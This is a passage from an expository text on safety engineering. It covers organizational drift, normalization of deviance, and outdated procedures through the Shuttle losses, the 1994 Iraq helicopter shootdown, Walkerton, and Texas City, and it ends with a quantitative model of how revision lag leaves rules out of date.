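The best-known explanation is in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He models an organization's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organization goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third its work is no longer safe.

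Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that managers push for efficiency, which moves the operating point away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move it towards the safety boundary. Nobody knows exactly where that boundary is, so the diagram has another line for where people believe it is.

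Suppose the council cuts the hours of the caretaker who heats the village hall. The caretaker starts lighting the heater on the way to another job instead of staying to watch it. The council has saved money and the caretaker has avoided unpaid work, but neither has decided to make the hall less safe. In a large organization many people make such adjustments, and the safety of each one depends on what others have done in departments they never see. Rasmussen concludes that an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour can eventually trigger an accident, and that if this trigger were prevented, another would probably cause the accident instead.

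Leveson applies this to the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Under pressure to cut costs, the company had stopped the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. On the night of the accident, the alarms and several other defences were out of action at once. These defences had failed for related reasons over a long period, which an investigator who studied only that night could mistake for terrible luck. A similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic.

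Cases like Bhopal fit Rasmussen's model, though he built it partly to explain such cases. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* adds a computer simulation in which the pressures he described produce the drift he described. The simulation shows that his explanation is coherent and that the pressures would be enough to cause drift, but not how strong they are in any real company.

This kind of drift does not always make the neglected rule outdated. The instruction on the caretaker's card to stay with the heater is still good advice. But other rules may depend on people following the neglected one. When an airline's mechanics begin to tighten bolts by feel, the instruction to use a torque wrench is still correct, but an inspection interval calculated for properly tightened bolts may now be too long. The people who set the interval have no reason to look at it again.

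### Practical drift and the normalization of deviance

Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift from his study of the American helicopters that US fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994. In Dekker's summary, it is a shift from tightly coupled rules to loosely coupled practice. Work is tightly coupled when one person's action immediately affects others and there is no time to recover. Rules often assume that worst case. On most days there is time to recover, so the rules seem excessive and each group settles into more convenient practices. This becomes dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on one another again and each assumes that the rest are still following the rules.

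The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* ten years earlier. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any erosion. After the first incident, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the Shuttle could tolerate it. That conclusion set a precedent, so they treated later erosion as expected and took each safe return as evidence for accepting a little more.

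The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same sequence with foam breaking off the Shuttle's fuel tank, which the design had not allowed for either. Managers came to label foam strikes "in-family", meaning within previous experience. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. The programme had classified earlier losses from the same part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but it did not classify this one that way, and *Columbia* flew two missions later.

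The three accounts overlap but treat the written rule differently. In Snook's, the rule stays the same while practice moves away from it, mostly out of managers' sight. In Vaughan's, experts change the standard of what is acceptable in signed official reviews. Rasmussen's model needs only pressures and a boundary, not a written rule. An audit that compares practice with the written rule might therefore catch Snook's practical drift but could miss Vaughan's normalized anomaly, because the paperwork would be in order.

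Dekker draws on this literature to list what helps deviance become normal:

- Designers write rules for the worst case, so the rules do not match the work most of the time.
- Organizations emphasize local efficiency. Punctuality is easy to measure, and it is much harder to measure how much safety a crew has given up for it.
- People take past success as a guarantee of future safety, and each success at a small distance from the rule becomes the starting point for the next small step.

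He adds that the departures eventually become routine, so newcomers learn them as the way to do the job. Supervisors who see only good results assume everyone is following the procedures.

Most of the evidence consists of detailed histories of accidents. Snook studied one shootdown and Vaughan one programme. The *Columbia* board studied the same agency as Vaughan and cited her book, so its report is not wholly independent confirmation. The board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one booster engineers left before *Challenger*.

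The field studies of cockpits and chemical plants record how far practice departs from the written procedures at one time, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing. The survey in which workers with better procedures deviated less fits the first item on Dekker's list. To demonstrate drift, researchers would have to observe the same work repeatedly over several years, including in organizations that never have an accident.

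### Waivers that nobody reviews

A waiver is official permission to operate without meeting a requirement. The Shuttle programme listed 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in the most serious category, covering component failures that could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of these because it could not redesign or replace the component. Over 1,100 of the waivers, more than 36 per cent, had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

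The number of waivers is less damning than it looks, because a spacecraft inevitably has some parts with no substitute and a waiver at least records that someone considered the problem. Leaving a third of them unreviewed for ten years is harder to defend. Each waiver depended on what engineers could do at the time and how the Shuttle was flying, and either could change in ten years. A committee had already complained in 1988 that waiver decisions were subjective and that the justifications leaned towards proving the design safe. The database was also so awkward that only the most expert users could work with its waiver section.

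The foam problem shows how waivers can make a sound rule ineffective. The programme had failed to stop the shedding, so it waived the requirement before each flight. The requirement remained in force on paper and the managers who signed the waivers knew about the foam, but nothing enforced the constraint that debris must not damage the heat protection.

After the accident NASA changed how it made the foam, added cameras and developed ways to inspect and repair the orbiter. Leveson argues that it could in theory have done the same before, and says that it resolved most of the other waived hazards too. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* quotes a manager who said that the programme had also cleared out clutter and out-of-date paperwork, so the list had mixed real dangers with obsolete ones. (SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, does not allow waivers, and had made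 only one exception by the time Leveson wrote.)

### Whether anyone can see drift in advance

After an accident, a series of ordinary decisions looks like a slide towards disaster. Critics object that nobody could have seen the slide at the time, because organizations are always adapting and most adaptations do no harm. The *Columbia* board concedes much of this. The physicist Richard Feynman had compared flying with known O-ring problems to Russian roulette, and the board replies that the comparison is possible only in hindsight. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, so engineers received mixed signals, and each decision to fly seemed correct on its own.

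Leveson, following Rasmussen, replies that adaptation moves in a predictable direction because people are optimizing under known pressures, so designers can prevent it or managers can detect it during operations. The argument about direction is convincing. If a programme loses 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade while keeping an ambitious launch schedule, as the Shuttle programme did, an analyst can expect its safety margins to shrink but can't say which will go first, or when. Leveson's stronger claim, that a system reaches a point where an accident is inevitable unless someone reduces the risk, is difficult to test because nobody can rerun Bhopal without the error that set it off.

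The objection also confuses knowing that foam would destroy *Columbia*, which took hindsight, with knowing that foam was coming off in violation of the design requirements, which was apparent long before. The DC-10 airliner is an even clearer case. Its manufacturer had estimated that an engine would lose power during take-off and damage the slats, the movable surfaces at the front of the wing, on fewer than one in a billion flights. This happened four times in the first few years, without causing alarm, before it led to an accident. A single occurrence should have been enough to cast doubt on the estimate.

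Comparing operations with assumptions written down beforehand therefore answers part of the objection, but the problem of volume remains. Departures from written procedures are common even in successful work, and before it lost *Columbia*, the Shuttle programme was collecting 600 different measurements each month. Leveson doubts that any general set of warning signs would work across an industry, and recommends deriving them from the safety constraints of the particular system. That leaves fewer things to watch, but someone still has to judge which departures matter, usually while the work is going well.

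## Three accidents in which the rules stayed behind

The United States and its allies began Operation Provide Comfort in 1991 to protect Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq. Their aircraft kept Iraqi planes out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and the operation ran for about three years without a major accident. On the morning of 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters inside the zone. The fighter pilots had mistaken them for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. All 26 people aboard the Black Hawks died.

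Leveson devotes a chapter to the shootdown, drawing on the official investigations, Snook's study and a book by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims. The investigators identified 130 contributing factors. By the time of the shootdown, several written rules no longer matched the work, for different reasons. The mismatches that look worst were not always the ones that mattered.

### How the Black Hawks came to fly by different rules

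An AWACS, a converted airliner with a large radar, served as a flying control tower. On board, an en-route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and a zone controller handled those inside it. A pilot entering the zone had to transfer to the zone controller, switch to the zone's radio frequency and set the zone's identification code. When fighters electronically queried an unknown aircraft, its automatic reply included this code. Every flight had to appear in an order the Air Force published the day before, and no aircraft could enter until fighters had searched the zone for Iraqi aircraft.

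By 1994 the Black Hawks departed from all of these rules in some way. They flew almost daily from Diyarbakir in Turkey to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq where the Army had a small headquarters. They spent only a few minutes in the zone on that route, and switching controllers would have meant two handovers and two frequency changes, so AWACS crews left them with the en-route controller. This reduced radio traffic, which pilots and controllers tried to keep to a minimum, and it did no harm while the helicopters stayed near the border.

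The helicopters also stayed on the en-route frequency. Piper attended the hearings, where the operation's commander testified that staff had presented this arrangement to him as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jam frequency-hopping system. The official accident report and Snook's book both leave this out, and without it, staying on that frequency looks like a mistake by the Army pilots.

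The F-15 pilots had a rule for the same problem. When certain aircraft without the hopping system were in the zone, the fighters had to transmit in the ordinary way. The list of those aircraft left out the Black Hawk, so even if the helicopter crews had been on the zone frequency, they could not have heard the fighter pilots discussing them. Leveson suspects that the people who wrote the F-15 procedures were never told of the decision about the helicopters' frequency. If so, the omission resulted from poor coordination, and the list may have been wrong from the start.

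The identification code is a clearer case of a rule left behind. Until about two years before the shootdown, all aircraft used the same code everywhere. Then someone on the air staff gave the zone a separate code and announced the change in the daily order. Messengers delivered a printed version of the order around Incirlik, the Air Force's base in Turkey. The Army's helicopter unit received an electronic version that was otherwise identical but omitted the second code. For at least two years the Army pilots kept using the old code, as their copy of the order required. Controllers on the AWACS acknowledged afterwards that the helicopters had been using the wrong code for months, but none of them had corrected the crews.

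The rule about flight plans suited the Air Force, which scheduled its missions weeks ahead. Army crews often learned their destinations only when they reached Zakhu, after the Air Force had published the order. The order therefore gave their take-off times "as required", and the timeline that fighter pilots strapped to their knees did not show helicopters. Each evening the Army sent more detail to the operation's communications centre, but nobody had set up a procedure for passing it to the air staff who directed the fighters.

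F-16 pilots often flew low, where they might collide with a helicopter, so officers in their squadrons collected the Army's schedule from the centre themselves. The F-15 squadron across the street flew high and did not collect it. The operation's commander got his feedback from the places where the system happened to work. He flew with the F-16s, saw helicopter times in their briefings and assumed that every squadron received them. He also rode in the Black Hawks as a passenger and believed that the AWACS was following their position reports.

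### What differed on 14 April

The helicopters were carrying senior officers and officials to meet Kurdish leaders in Irbil, deep inside the zone. The flight's details were available unusually early. The commander had approved it the day before, and the communications centre received the destinations that evening but did not pass them on. An official exception allowed the helicopters into the strip near the border before the F-15s made the first search of the day, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots about it. For flights further in, the Army crews needed AWACS coverage, and they believed they had it because they had reported to the AWACS aircraft by radio.

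When they left Zakhu, the crews told the en-route controller that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", code names meant to keep flight plans from anyone listening in. The controller did not know that Lima was Irbil and thought the helicopters were staying near the border. After the shootdown he had to search the AWACS for the card that listed the names. At a later court-martial, the defence could not find one crew member at the AWACS home base who had ever used the code names.

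The helicopters then flew between mountains, which hid them from the radar. A surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to draw attention to their last known position. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute. Shortly after the F-15s entered the zone, the en-route controller deleted the helicopters' symbol. The lead fighter pilot soon picked up a slow, low-flying aircraft on radar and asked the AWACS crew about it. The zone controller, who had never spoken to the helicopters, replied that he had nothing there. When the pilot asked again, he was told that there was a radar contact, but not that it might be friendly.

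Neither of the pilots' electronic queries got a lasting friendly reply from the helicopters. Each pilot made one visual pass, and the leader compared what he had seen with a book of silhouettes. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds, and the pilots' training pictures had shown Black Hawks without the tanks. Both pilots fired about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

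Leveson attributes the failure of the handover habit to the helicopters going deeper and staying longer than normal, but also notes that they had often flown this far in during the previous three years, so a deep flight alone was not enough. This time it coincided with the day's first fighter search, a mountainous route, F-15 pilots who rarely met Army helicopters, and an AWACS crew on its first day together. Snook also gives weight to a broken console, which had forced the en-route controller to move from his usual seat beside the zone controller. Leveson answers convincingly that the crews did not hand over helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side, and that the en-route controller could not have passed on a position he did not know.

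### The instructors and the missing procedure

The operation's planners had expected training and practice to diverge. AWACS crews trained in Oklahoma and came to Turkey for about thirty days at a time, so the planners permanently stationed instructors there who flew with each new crew on its first mission, answered questions and explained how the work was really done. In STAMP's terms, the instructors were there to keep the crews' process models current.

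On 14 April two instructors were on board, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep at the back. The crew could have used their help, because it had received only one of the two required simulator sessions and some members had missed that one. The simulator used old maps and stricter rules of engagement than those in force, and it did not include Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft.

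An alert instructor might not have prevented the shootdown. Leaving helicopters with the en-route controller was local practice, which the instructors were there to teach. Another controller testified that the instructor who slept through the flight had earlier told the crew about helicopters in the zone, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." The instructors were meant to close the gap between training and practice, but they were also passing on the dangerous part of the practice.

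Snook and Piper disagree about whether the crew broke a written rule on helicopters. According to Snook, there were no explicit or written procedures for controlling helicopters, and crews had no instructions for when they lost contact, which happened often. The en-route controller testified to this too. Piper cites an AWACS operations manual that required crews to record a helicopter's position in a special logbook every five minutes over Turkey and every two minutes over Iraq, because radar contact was so often lost. Leveson found nothing in the public parts of the accident report to show whether anyone kept this logbook.

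Snook and Piper could both be largely right, since a duty to log helicopters' positions is separate from the question of who should control them. But their accounts lead to different diagnoses. If Piper is right, the crews had a sound rule that had fallen so far out of use that experienced controllers did not remember it. If Snook is right, the crews were stretching procedures for fighters to cover aircraft that nobody had provided for. Logging a position every two minutes would at least have shown that the helicopters were not near the border.

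### A plan that nobody finished revising

The operation's basic plan, issued in July 1991, set out who was responsible for what. That September the US commander in Europe changed the organization to suit a different mission, with more aircraft and far fewer ground troops, and ordered the task force to revise its plan. Staff began the revision that year, but in 1994 the accident board found no evidence that anyone had completed it.

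In the reorganization, the operation lost the position responsible for communication between the Army helicopters and the air staff, and nobody reassigned its duties. Some coordination continued informally. The helicopter unit stopped sending anyone to the weekly scheduling meeting in December 1993, and the last staff member who seems to have actively coordinated helicopter flying with the air staff left in January 1994. By April, key officers either did not know the plan existed or thought it was too old to apply, but the airspace order that every pilot had to obey still largely followed it.

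The commanders had at least one warning. In October 1993 the helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. The pilots got new radios only after the shootdown.

Commanders made some corrections quickly once they had a reason to. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, records that commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order within 24 hours and defined the AWACS crew's responsibilities more precisely. Hundreds of other corrections followed. Helicopter pilots had to use the zone's frequency and code and contact the AWACS at least every twenty minutes, and controllers had to broadcast the helicopters' positions to everyone in the zone. The Army painted white strips on the rotor blades so that pilots could recognize a Black Hawk from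 above.

### Whether outdated rules explain the shootdown

The accident board's president blamed the helicopters' old identification code for the lack of an electronic reply. GAO concluded that this was wrong. With the settings the F-15 pilots said they had used, they should have received some reply whatever code the Black Hawks had set, and the AWACS was receiving replies at the time. Tests with the same fighters never explained the failure. The code instruction had been out of date for two years, but it probably did little to cause the deaths.

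Disobedience by the F-15 pilots mattered more than the board's report suggested. The airspace order required fighter pilots who met an unknown aircraft to report to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS who could stop an engagement. The F-15 pilots spoke to the controllers but never contacted him. The requirement was current, and a senior officer had repeated it orally about a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept. Officials told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots was poor at the time and that the pilots had no reason to hurry because the helicopters were slow. However, a member of the board's team thought that pilots might not commonly have made this report.

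If the pilots had reported and waited, the helicopters would probably have survived, though the officer on the AWACS believed the helicopters had already landed. Breaking a current rule explains why the pilots fired so soon, but not why they were so sure that no friendly helicopter was there. According to the daily order, the timeline, the morning briefing and two last-minute radio checks, they were first into the zone. That information was wrong because the Army and the Air Force were still working from arrangements that no longer connected them.

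Some of the problems existed from the beginning. The two services bought incompatible radios, and it seems nobody ever wrote a handover procedure that accounted for helicopters. Because the plan had not been revised, the people who could have dealt with these problems did not consider it their job. The disciplinary process focused on people lower in the chain of command. Investigators considered charges against 14 officers, but only the AWACS senior director was court-martialed, and he was acquitted.

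### Walkerton's laboratory reports

In May 2000 heavy rain carried bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Dennis O'Connor, who led the public inquiry, traced the contamination and the slow response in his report.

Under a provincial guideline, a laboratory that found unsafe drinking water was to notify the Ministry of the Environment. The ministry would tell the local medical officer of health, who could advise residents to boil their water. The guideline had no legal force, but this hardly mattered while government laboratories did the testing, because the people who had to follow it worked for the government.

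Private laboratories could compete for the work from 1993, when the ministry began to charge for its tests, but very few towns switched. In 1996 the government laboratories stopped routine testing. Officials had proposed a transition of two to three years, but a newly elected government cut it to two months. According to *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, a chapter of the Walkerton Inquiry's report, nobody considered whether the reporting guideline now had to become law. Private laboratories that tested blood or stool samples already had a legal duty to report certain diseases to the medical officer within 24 hours, but those that tested drinking water had no such duty. The water laboratories also needed no accreditation and did not have to employ a scientist.

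The ministry knew that reporting mattered and recommended that towns write a reporting clause into their laboratory contracts. But it sent this advice only to towns that had asked for an earlier guidance document, and there is no evidence that Walkerton had. The ministry's one letter to the private laboratories about the change did not mention reporting.

Warnings reached the government for years:

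- In 1995, before the change, the Ministry of Health asked local health units whether they were hearing about bad results. Of the 21 that replied, six were getting them from the environment ministry as the guideline required.
- In January 1997 a supervisor at the environment ministry wrote that he could almost guarantee that private laboratories were not reporting in the vast majority of cases.
- Two months later the ministry's own office for the Walkerton area checked four laboratories and found that two were not reporting. It told nobody higher up.
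- In August 1997 the health minister wrote to the environment minister asking for a change in the law or an assurance. The reply was that the existing guideline dealt with the matter.

The Walkerton Inquiry attributes the inaction partly to the government's dislike of new regulation. A ministry lawyer who was asked about the options in 1997 doubted that a reporting rule would be "even a starter".

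A committee drafted a revision in 1998 after noticing that the guideline assumed government laboratories. It proposed that a laboratory should notify only the owner of the waterworks, who would notify the medical officer. The ministry delayed the change for unrelated reasons, and a similar proposal was under discussion in January 2000. The revision would have matched the guideline to the new division of work but removed the independent check on the waterworks, which shows that updating a rule can weaken its enforcement of a safety constraint.

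Walkerton did not feel the effects of privatization for more than three years, because its first private laboratory followed the guideline. The laboratory's president had been a microbiologist for the environment ministry until 1996. Between January and April 2000, the laboratory warned the ministry five times about bacteria in Walkerton's water. The ministry telephoned the town's waterworks and accepted its assurances, but broke the guideline by not telling the medical officer.

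In April the laboratory gave up this kind of testing because of pressure to cut prices. The replacement, A&L Canada Laboratories, did not know about the guideline. On 17 May it found gross contamination and told only the waterworks manager, Stan Koebel. Two days later, with people falling ill, Koebel assured health officials that the water was fine. The health unit warned residents on 21 May but did not see the results until 23 May. The inquiry concluded that if reporting had been a legal duty, A&L would have complied and residents would have been warned by 19 May. The earlier warning would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, but very probably none of the deaths.

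### Falsified records and an old approval

For more than twenty years, staff at the Walkerton waterworks broke the rules by skipping the daily chlorine measurement on most days and writing invented figures in the records. O'Connor (2002), in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, found that proper daily measurements would very probably have made the outbreak much smaller. He also found that either a binding reporting rule or an honest answer from Koebel on 19 May would have prevented the same 300 to 400 illnesses.

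Those illnesses therefore had two causes, and correcting either would have prevented them. The government still shares responsibility, because a rule that sends results straight to the health authorities works even when a manager lies. But even by the inquiry's upper estimate, the unrevised reporting rule accounts for about one illness in six.

O'Connor concluded that automatic monitors at the contaminated well, Well 5, would have prevented the outbreak altogether by detecting the problem and allowing the operators to stop the water before it reached the town. The ministry had approved the well in 1979 without attaching operating conditions, although officials already knew that surface water might get into it. By 1992 the ministry routinely attached conditions to new approvals, and in 1994 it adopted a requirement for continuous monitoring at wells of this type. It never went back to check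 the existing approvals, and its inspectors were not instructed to look for old wells that needed monitors.

The well's approval did not match newer standards, but it had been weak from the start because the well was always vulnerable. The later standards gave the ministry a chance to correct it. Bad original design, left uncorrected, explains more of the Walkerton outbreak than the reporting rule that privatization had made outdated.

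In August 2000, Ontario made laboratory reporting a legal duty and began requiring accreditation. The *Safe Drinking Water Act, 2002* provided for the regulation of water systems and water testing. By May 2002, according to the province's progress list, *Part One Recommendations*, the ministry's local offices and the health units had begun meeting regularly.

### Texas City's start-up procedure

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance. Hot liquid hydrocarbons poured through the relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air, then erupted from the stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or near temporary trailers that the refinery had placed nearby for contractors.

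The start-up procedure required operators to keep the level gauge at the bottom of the tower reading about half full, while an automatic valve let liquid out as more came in. The gauge covered only about the lowest nine feet of a tower some 170 feet tall. On the day of the accident, the operators filled the tower past the top of the gauge and then fed in more liquid for about three hours with the outlet closed. The gauge falsely showed a normal, slowly falling level.

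The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that the level or the pressure had also gone abnormally high in most start-ups over the previous five years. Operators overfilled because too low a level could interrupt flow through the furnace that heated the liquid and damage the furnace, whereas a high level had never caused them visible trouble. BP did not investigate these start-ups as near misses.

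The Board found the procedure outdated. Managers had not revised it as the unit changed, and it gave operators no help with recurring start-up problems. Operators had come to believe they could change or skip its steps. US regulations require a company to certify every year that its operating procedures are current and accurate, and the refinery's managers had certified this one.

An outdated rule is a weaker explanation here than at Walkerton or over Iraq. The instructions to keep the tower half full and to let liquid out were still right, and following them would have prevented the accident. Old equipment also made the error far deadlier, because a modern system would have sent the liquid to a closed drum and a flare. The neglected text does help explain why breaking the procedure had become normal, since a procedure that openly addressed the fear of damaging the furnace would have been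 easier to follow. Afterwards the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's standards body, issued guidance on where to put trailers, and BP promised to stop using open stacks of this kind.

### What the mismatches had in common

The mismatches can be set side by side, with Walkerton divided in two because its reporting rule and its well approval went wrong separately.

| Case | What changed | What stayed behind | Missing feedback | Duration before the accident |
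|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | The mission and the organization, then the identification codes | The operations plan and the Army's copy of the daily order | Whether flight details reached the F-15 pilots and the controllers | About two and a half years for the plan, at least two for the codes |
| Walkerton, reporting | Private laboratories took over testing | A voluntary guideline written for government laboratories | A systematic check on which laboratories were reporting | More than three and a half years |
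| Walkerton, Well 5 | The ministry's standards | An approval without conditions | A review of which old wells needed monitors | Six years from the 1994 requirement |
| Texas City | The unit and the way operators started it | The start-up procedure | Investigation of abnormal start-ups | At least five years |

In Iraq and at Walkerton, people who kept working the old way hid the mismatch for much of that time. In Iraq, a staff officer kept coordinating helicopter flights after the formal post had gone, but left three months before the shootdown. At Walkerton, a former government microbiologist kept reporting to the government, but the microbiologist's laboratory stopped testing a few weeks before the outbreak. Two accidents cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that a resignation or a new contractor can make an old rule dangerous long after the change that made it outdated.

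The missing feedback also had different causes, which need different fixes. The commander in Iraq had an honest but unrepresentative view because he flew with the only group of fighter pilots who had the helicopter times. In Ontario, officials had accurate reports from several sources, but those with the power to change the rule did not act on them. At Texas City, the refinery's computers had recorded the levels and pressures of each earlier start-up, but the annual certificate gave managers a reason not to look at them.

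## How long a procedure stays out of date

Revision lag is the time between a change in the work and the use of a procedure that takes the change into account. Someone has to notice the change, and someone with authority over the procedure has to judge that the change affects it. Then staff redraft the procedure, managers approve it, and the people who do the work learn it and start to use it. An organization can do most of these steps quickly and still spend years on one.

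In the Walkerton case, officials had warnings for years that laboratories were not reporting, but the government thought the old guideline was good enough. After the deaths, the province made reporting a legal duty in about three months. In Iraq, commanders corrected the daily order within 24 hours of the shootdown, after more than two years without a revised plan. In both cases, writing and approving a rule took little time once someone in power thought it mattered.

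### The delays in the managers' control loop

Leveson uses three terms from control theory for the delays in a control loop. Dead time is the delay before the equipment responds to a command, the time constant describes how slow the process itself is, and feedback delay is the wait between sensor readings.

Feedback delay, dead time and the time constant all have counterparts in the revision of a procedure if the managers who issue it are the controller and the staff's work is the controlled process. An annual review is a sensor that takes one reading a year, so the wait until someone notices a change is a feedback delay. The weeks a new rule spends in the post or on the training schedule are dead time, and the months experienced staff take to gradually give up the old habit correspond to a time constant.

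Judging, redrafting and approving a procedure do not fit any of the three terms, because they happen inside the controller. Leveson does count a pilot's response time among the delays that designers of the TCAS collision warning system must allow for. A thermostat decides almost instantly, but in an organization the decision can be the longest part of the lag, because a committee may not meet for months.

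According to Leveson, a controller dealing with dead time or a long time constant has to predict that an action will be needed before the need arises. If feedback is delayed, the controller has to predict when an earlier action has taken effect. Managers therefore need to start rewriting a procedure before the new equipment arrives, and they can't assume that a rule they approved on Monday governs the work on Tuesday.

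Lags at different levels can also add up. A company whose procedure follows an industry standard may have to wait for the standard to change, which can take years. Leveson wrote in 2004 that new technologies reached the market within two or three years of a discovery, compared with thirty years early in the twentieth century, and might be obsolete in five. A standard that took three years to revise would be out of date for more than half the life of such a product.

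### The arithmetic of regular reviews

Communications engineers measure how stale information is by its age. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a source that sends status updates to a monitor, as a car might broadcast its position to other cars. The age of the monitor's information is the time since the source generated the newest update that has arrived. Age rises steadily until a newer update arrives, then drops, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw.

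The same measure works for a written rule. Suppose an organization reviews a procedure every T months, and each review takes L months to produce a rule that people use. With T = 12 and L = 2, a review on 1 January leads to a new rule on 1 March. On that day the rule reflects how work was done two months earlier. It stays in force until the following 1 March, when it reflects how work was done fourteen months earlier.

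In general the age climbs from L to L + T over each cycle. The area under one tooth of the saw is LT + T²/2, and dividing by T gives the average age:

average age = L + T/2

The general formula that Yates and colleagues derive for irregular updates reduces to this when the intervals and delays are fixed.

Age alone does not show how wrong a rule is, because a five-year-old procedure is still current if nothing has changed. *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (Kaswan, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a second measure, version age, the number of changes the receiver has not yet heard about. If c relevant changes happen each month, the rule in force lacks c(L + T/2) of them on average and c(L + T) at worst. The table shows the results for one change a month and a two-month process. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real organization.

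| When reviews happen | Changes missing on average | Changes missing at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Every twelve months | 8 | 14 |
| Every six months | 5 | 8 |
| Every three months | 3.5 | 5 |
| Every month | 2.5 | 3 |
| At each change | 2 | 2 |

The gains from more frequent review shrink quickly. Going from yearly to quarterly reviews removes more than half of the backlog, but even continuous review cannot bring the lag below L. Once reviews are frequent, the only way to improve much is to shorten drafting, approval and training. Cutting L by a month lowers the average age by a month, while cutting T by a month lowers it by half a month.

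If c doubles to two changes a month, annual reviews leave 16 changes missing on average instead of 8. Getting back to 8 requires cutting L + T/2 from 8 months to 4, for example by reviewing every four months. Cutting L alone would not be enough, because T/2 is already 6 months with annual reviews. If c doubled again to four changes a month, only continuous review would keep the average at 8 without shortening L. At any faster pace, the organization would have to shorten L as well.

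Postponing a review does harm even when the average interval between reviews stays the same. If reviews come alternately six and eighteen months apart instead of every twelve, the average age rises from 8 months to 9.5, and the worst case from 14 months to 20.

### Why L may not stay at two months

The table assumes that L is the same however often reviews happen. In practice, the same few people usually approve every revision, and drafts can pile up waiting for them.

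Kaswan and colleagues illustrate the problem using a car that queues status messages for its radio. The messages appear at random, and the radio sends them one at a time, in order. If the car produces messages so fast that the radio is always busy, a backlog forms and each message is stale by the time it goes out. If it produces very few, each message is fresh on arrival, but the other cars wait too long for the next one. The average age of the other cars' information is lowest when the radio is busy about 53 per cent of the time.

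A safety committee with no spare time will probably issue revisions that are already out of date, and adding more reviews could make its rules staler, though the best workload for a committee would differ from that for a radio. Some communication systems deal with a backlog by discarding a waiting update when a newer one arrives. A committee can do the same with drafts, as long as the newer draft includes everything in the older one.

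Part of L is also worth keeping, because the people who slow a revision down may be the ones who would find a mistake in it. SOHO's operations team could change A_CONFIG_N quickly because it consulted nobody outside the team, and nobody caught the missing restart function.

### What counting changes leaves out

The formula gives every relevant change equal weight, but one change can matter more than ten others. At Walkerton, the move to private laboratories would have counted as one missing update, the same as a new telephone number on the reporting form.

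The danger need not grow evenly with age, either. Yates and colleagues give the example of estimating a system's state from old data, where the error levels off if the system is stable but grows exponentially if it is unstable. A week-old temperature reading is still roughly right for a room with a working thermostat, while a ten-minute-old report on a fire may be useless.

For changes that accumulate, a better question is when the drift uses up the safety margin. If conditions move at a rate r each month, and the rule is safe until they have moved by m, the rule stays safe as long as

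r(L + T) < m

The condition uses the worst-case age, L + T, because the procedure has to be safe even on its last day in use. Suppose the evacuation plan for a growing town relies on roads that could carry 300 more households than the plan counts. Officials review the plan every year and take two months to put the new version into use, and each version restores the 300-household margin. If the town adds 20 households a month, the plan is never more than 280 behind and the roads are sufficient. At 30 a month, the plan is 240 behind on average, which is within the margin, but 420 behind by the end of each cycle, so the roads are inadequate for the last four months of every twelve. With quarterly reviews, the town could grow by almost 60 households a month before the roads became inadequate at any point in the cycle.

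A more serious problem is that the model assumes reviewers find every change. If they miss one in ten, those changes stay out of the rule, since later reviewers have no particular reason to look for them. After five years at one change a month, an annually reviewed rule would lack about eight recent changes that await the next revision and about five old ones that reviewers missed. Quarterly reviews would cut the recent ones to three or four but would not reduce the number of old ones.

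The Iraq shootdown shows how large this effect can be. The order that announced the new identification code came out every day, so by the formula nobody should have been more than a couple of days behind. The Army's pilots were behind for at least two years because their copy left the code out. Frequent publication did not help, and might even have reassured anyone who checked the date on the order. (How audits and change reviews find such gaps is a separate matter from how often a rule is reissued.)

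### Living with the delay

An organization that cannot revise its rules any faster can instead widen its margins, let people nearer the work decide, write rules that need revising less often, or change the work more slowly.

**Wider margins.** A larger margin m gives the organization more time before an old rule becomes unsafe. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. This reduces capacity, because more aircraft could use the same sky if they flew closer together. Similarly, a navy could reduce accidents on its aircraft carriers by landing aircraft more slowly, only in perfect weather and only with its best pilots, but its other pilots would not be trained for combat.

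Margins also erode as people grow used to success, so Leveson wants managers to respond quickly to an unsafe change, before the next one follows. A margin helps only with things that vary by degree, such as the distance between aircraft. The Army's pilots still wouldn't have known about the new code if aircraft had been kept farther apart.

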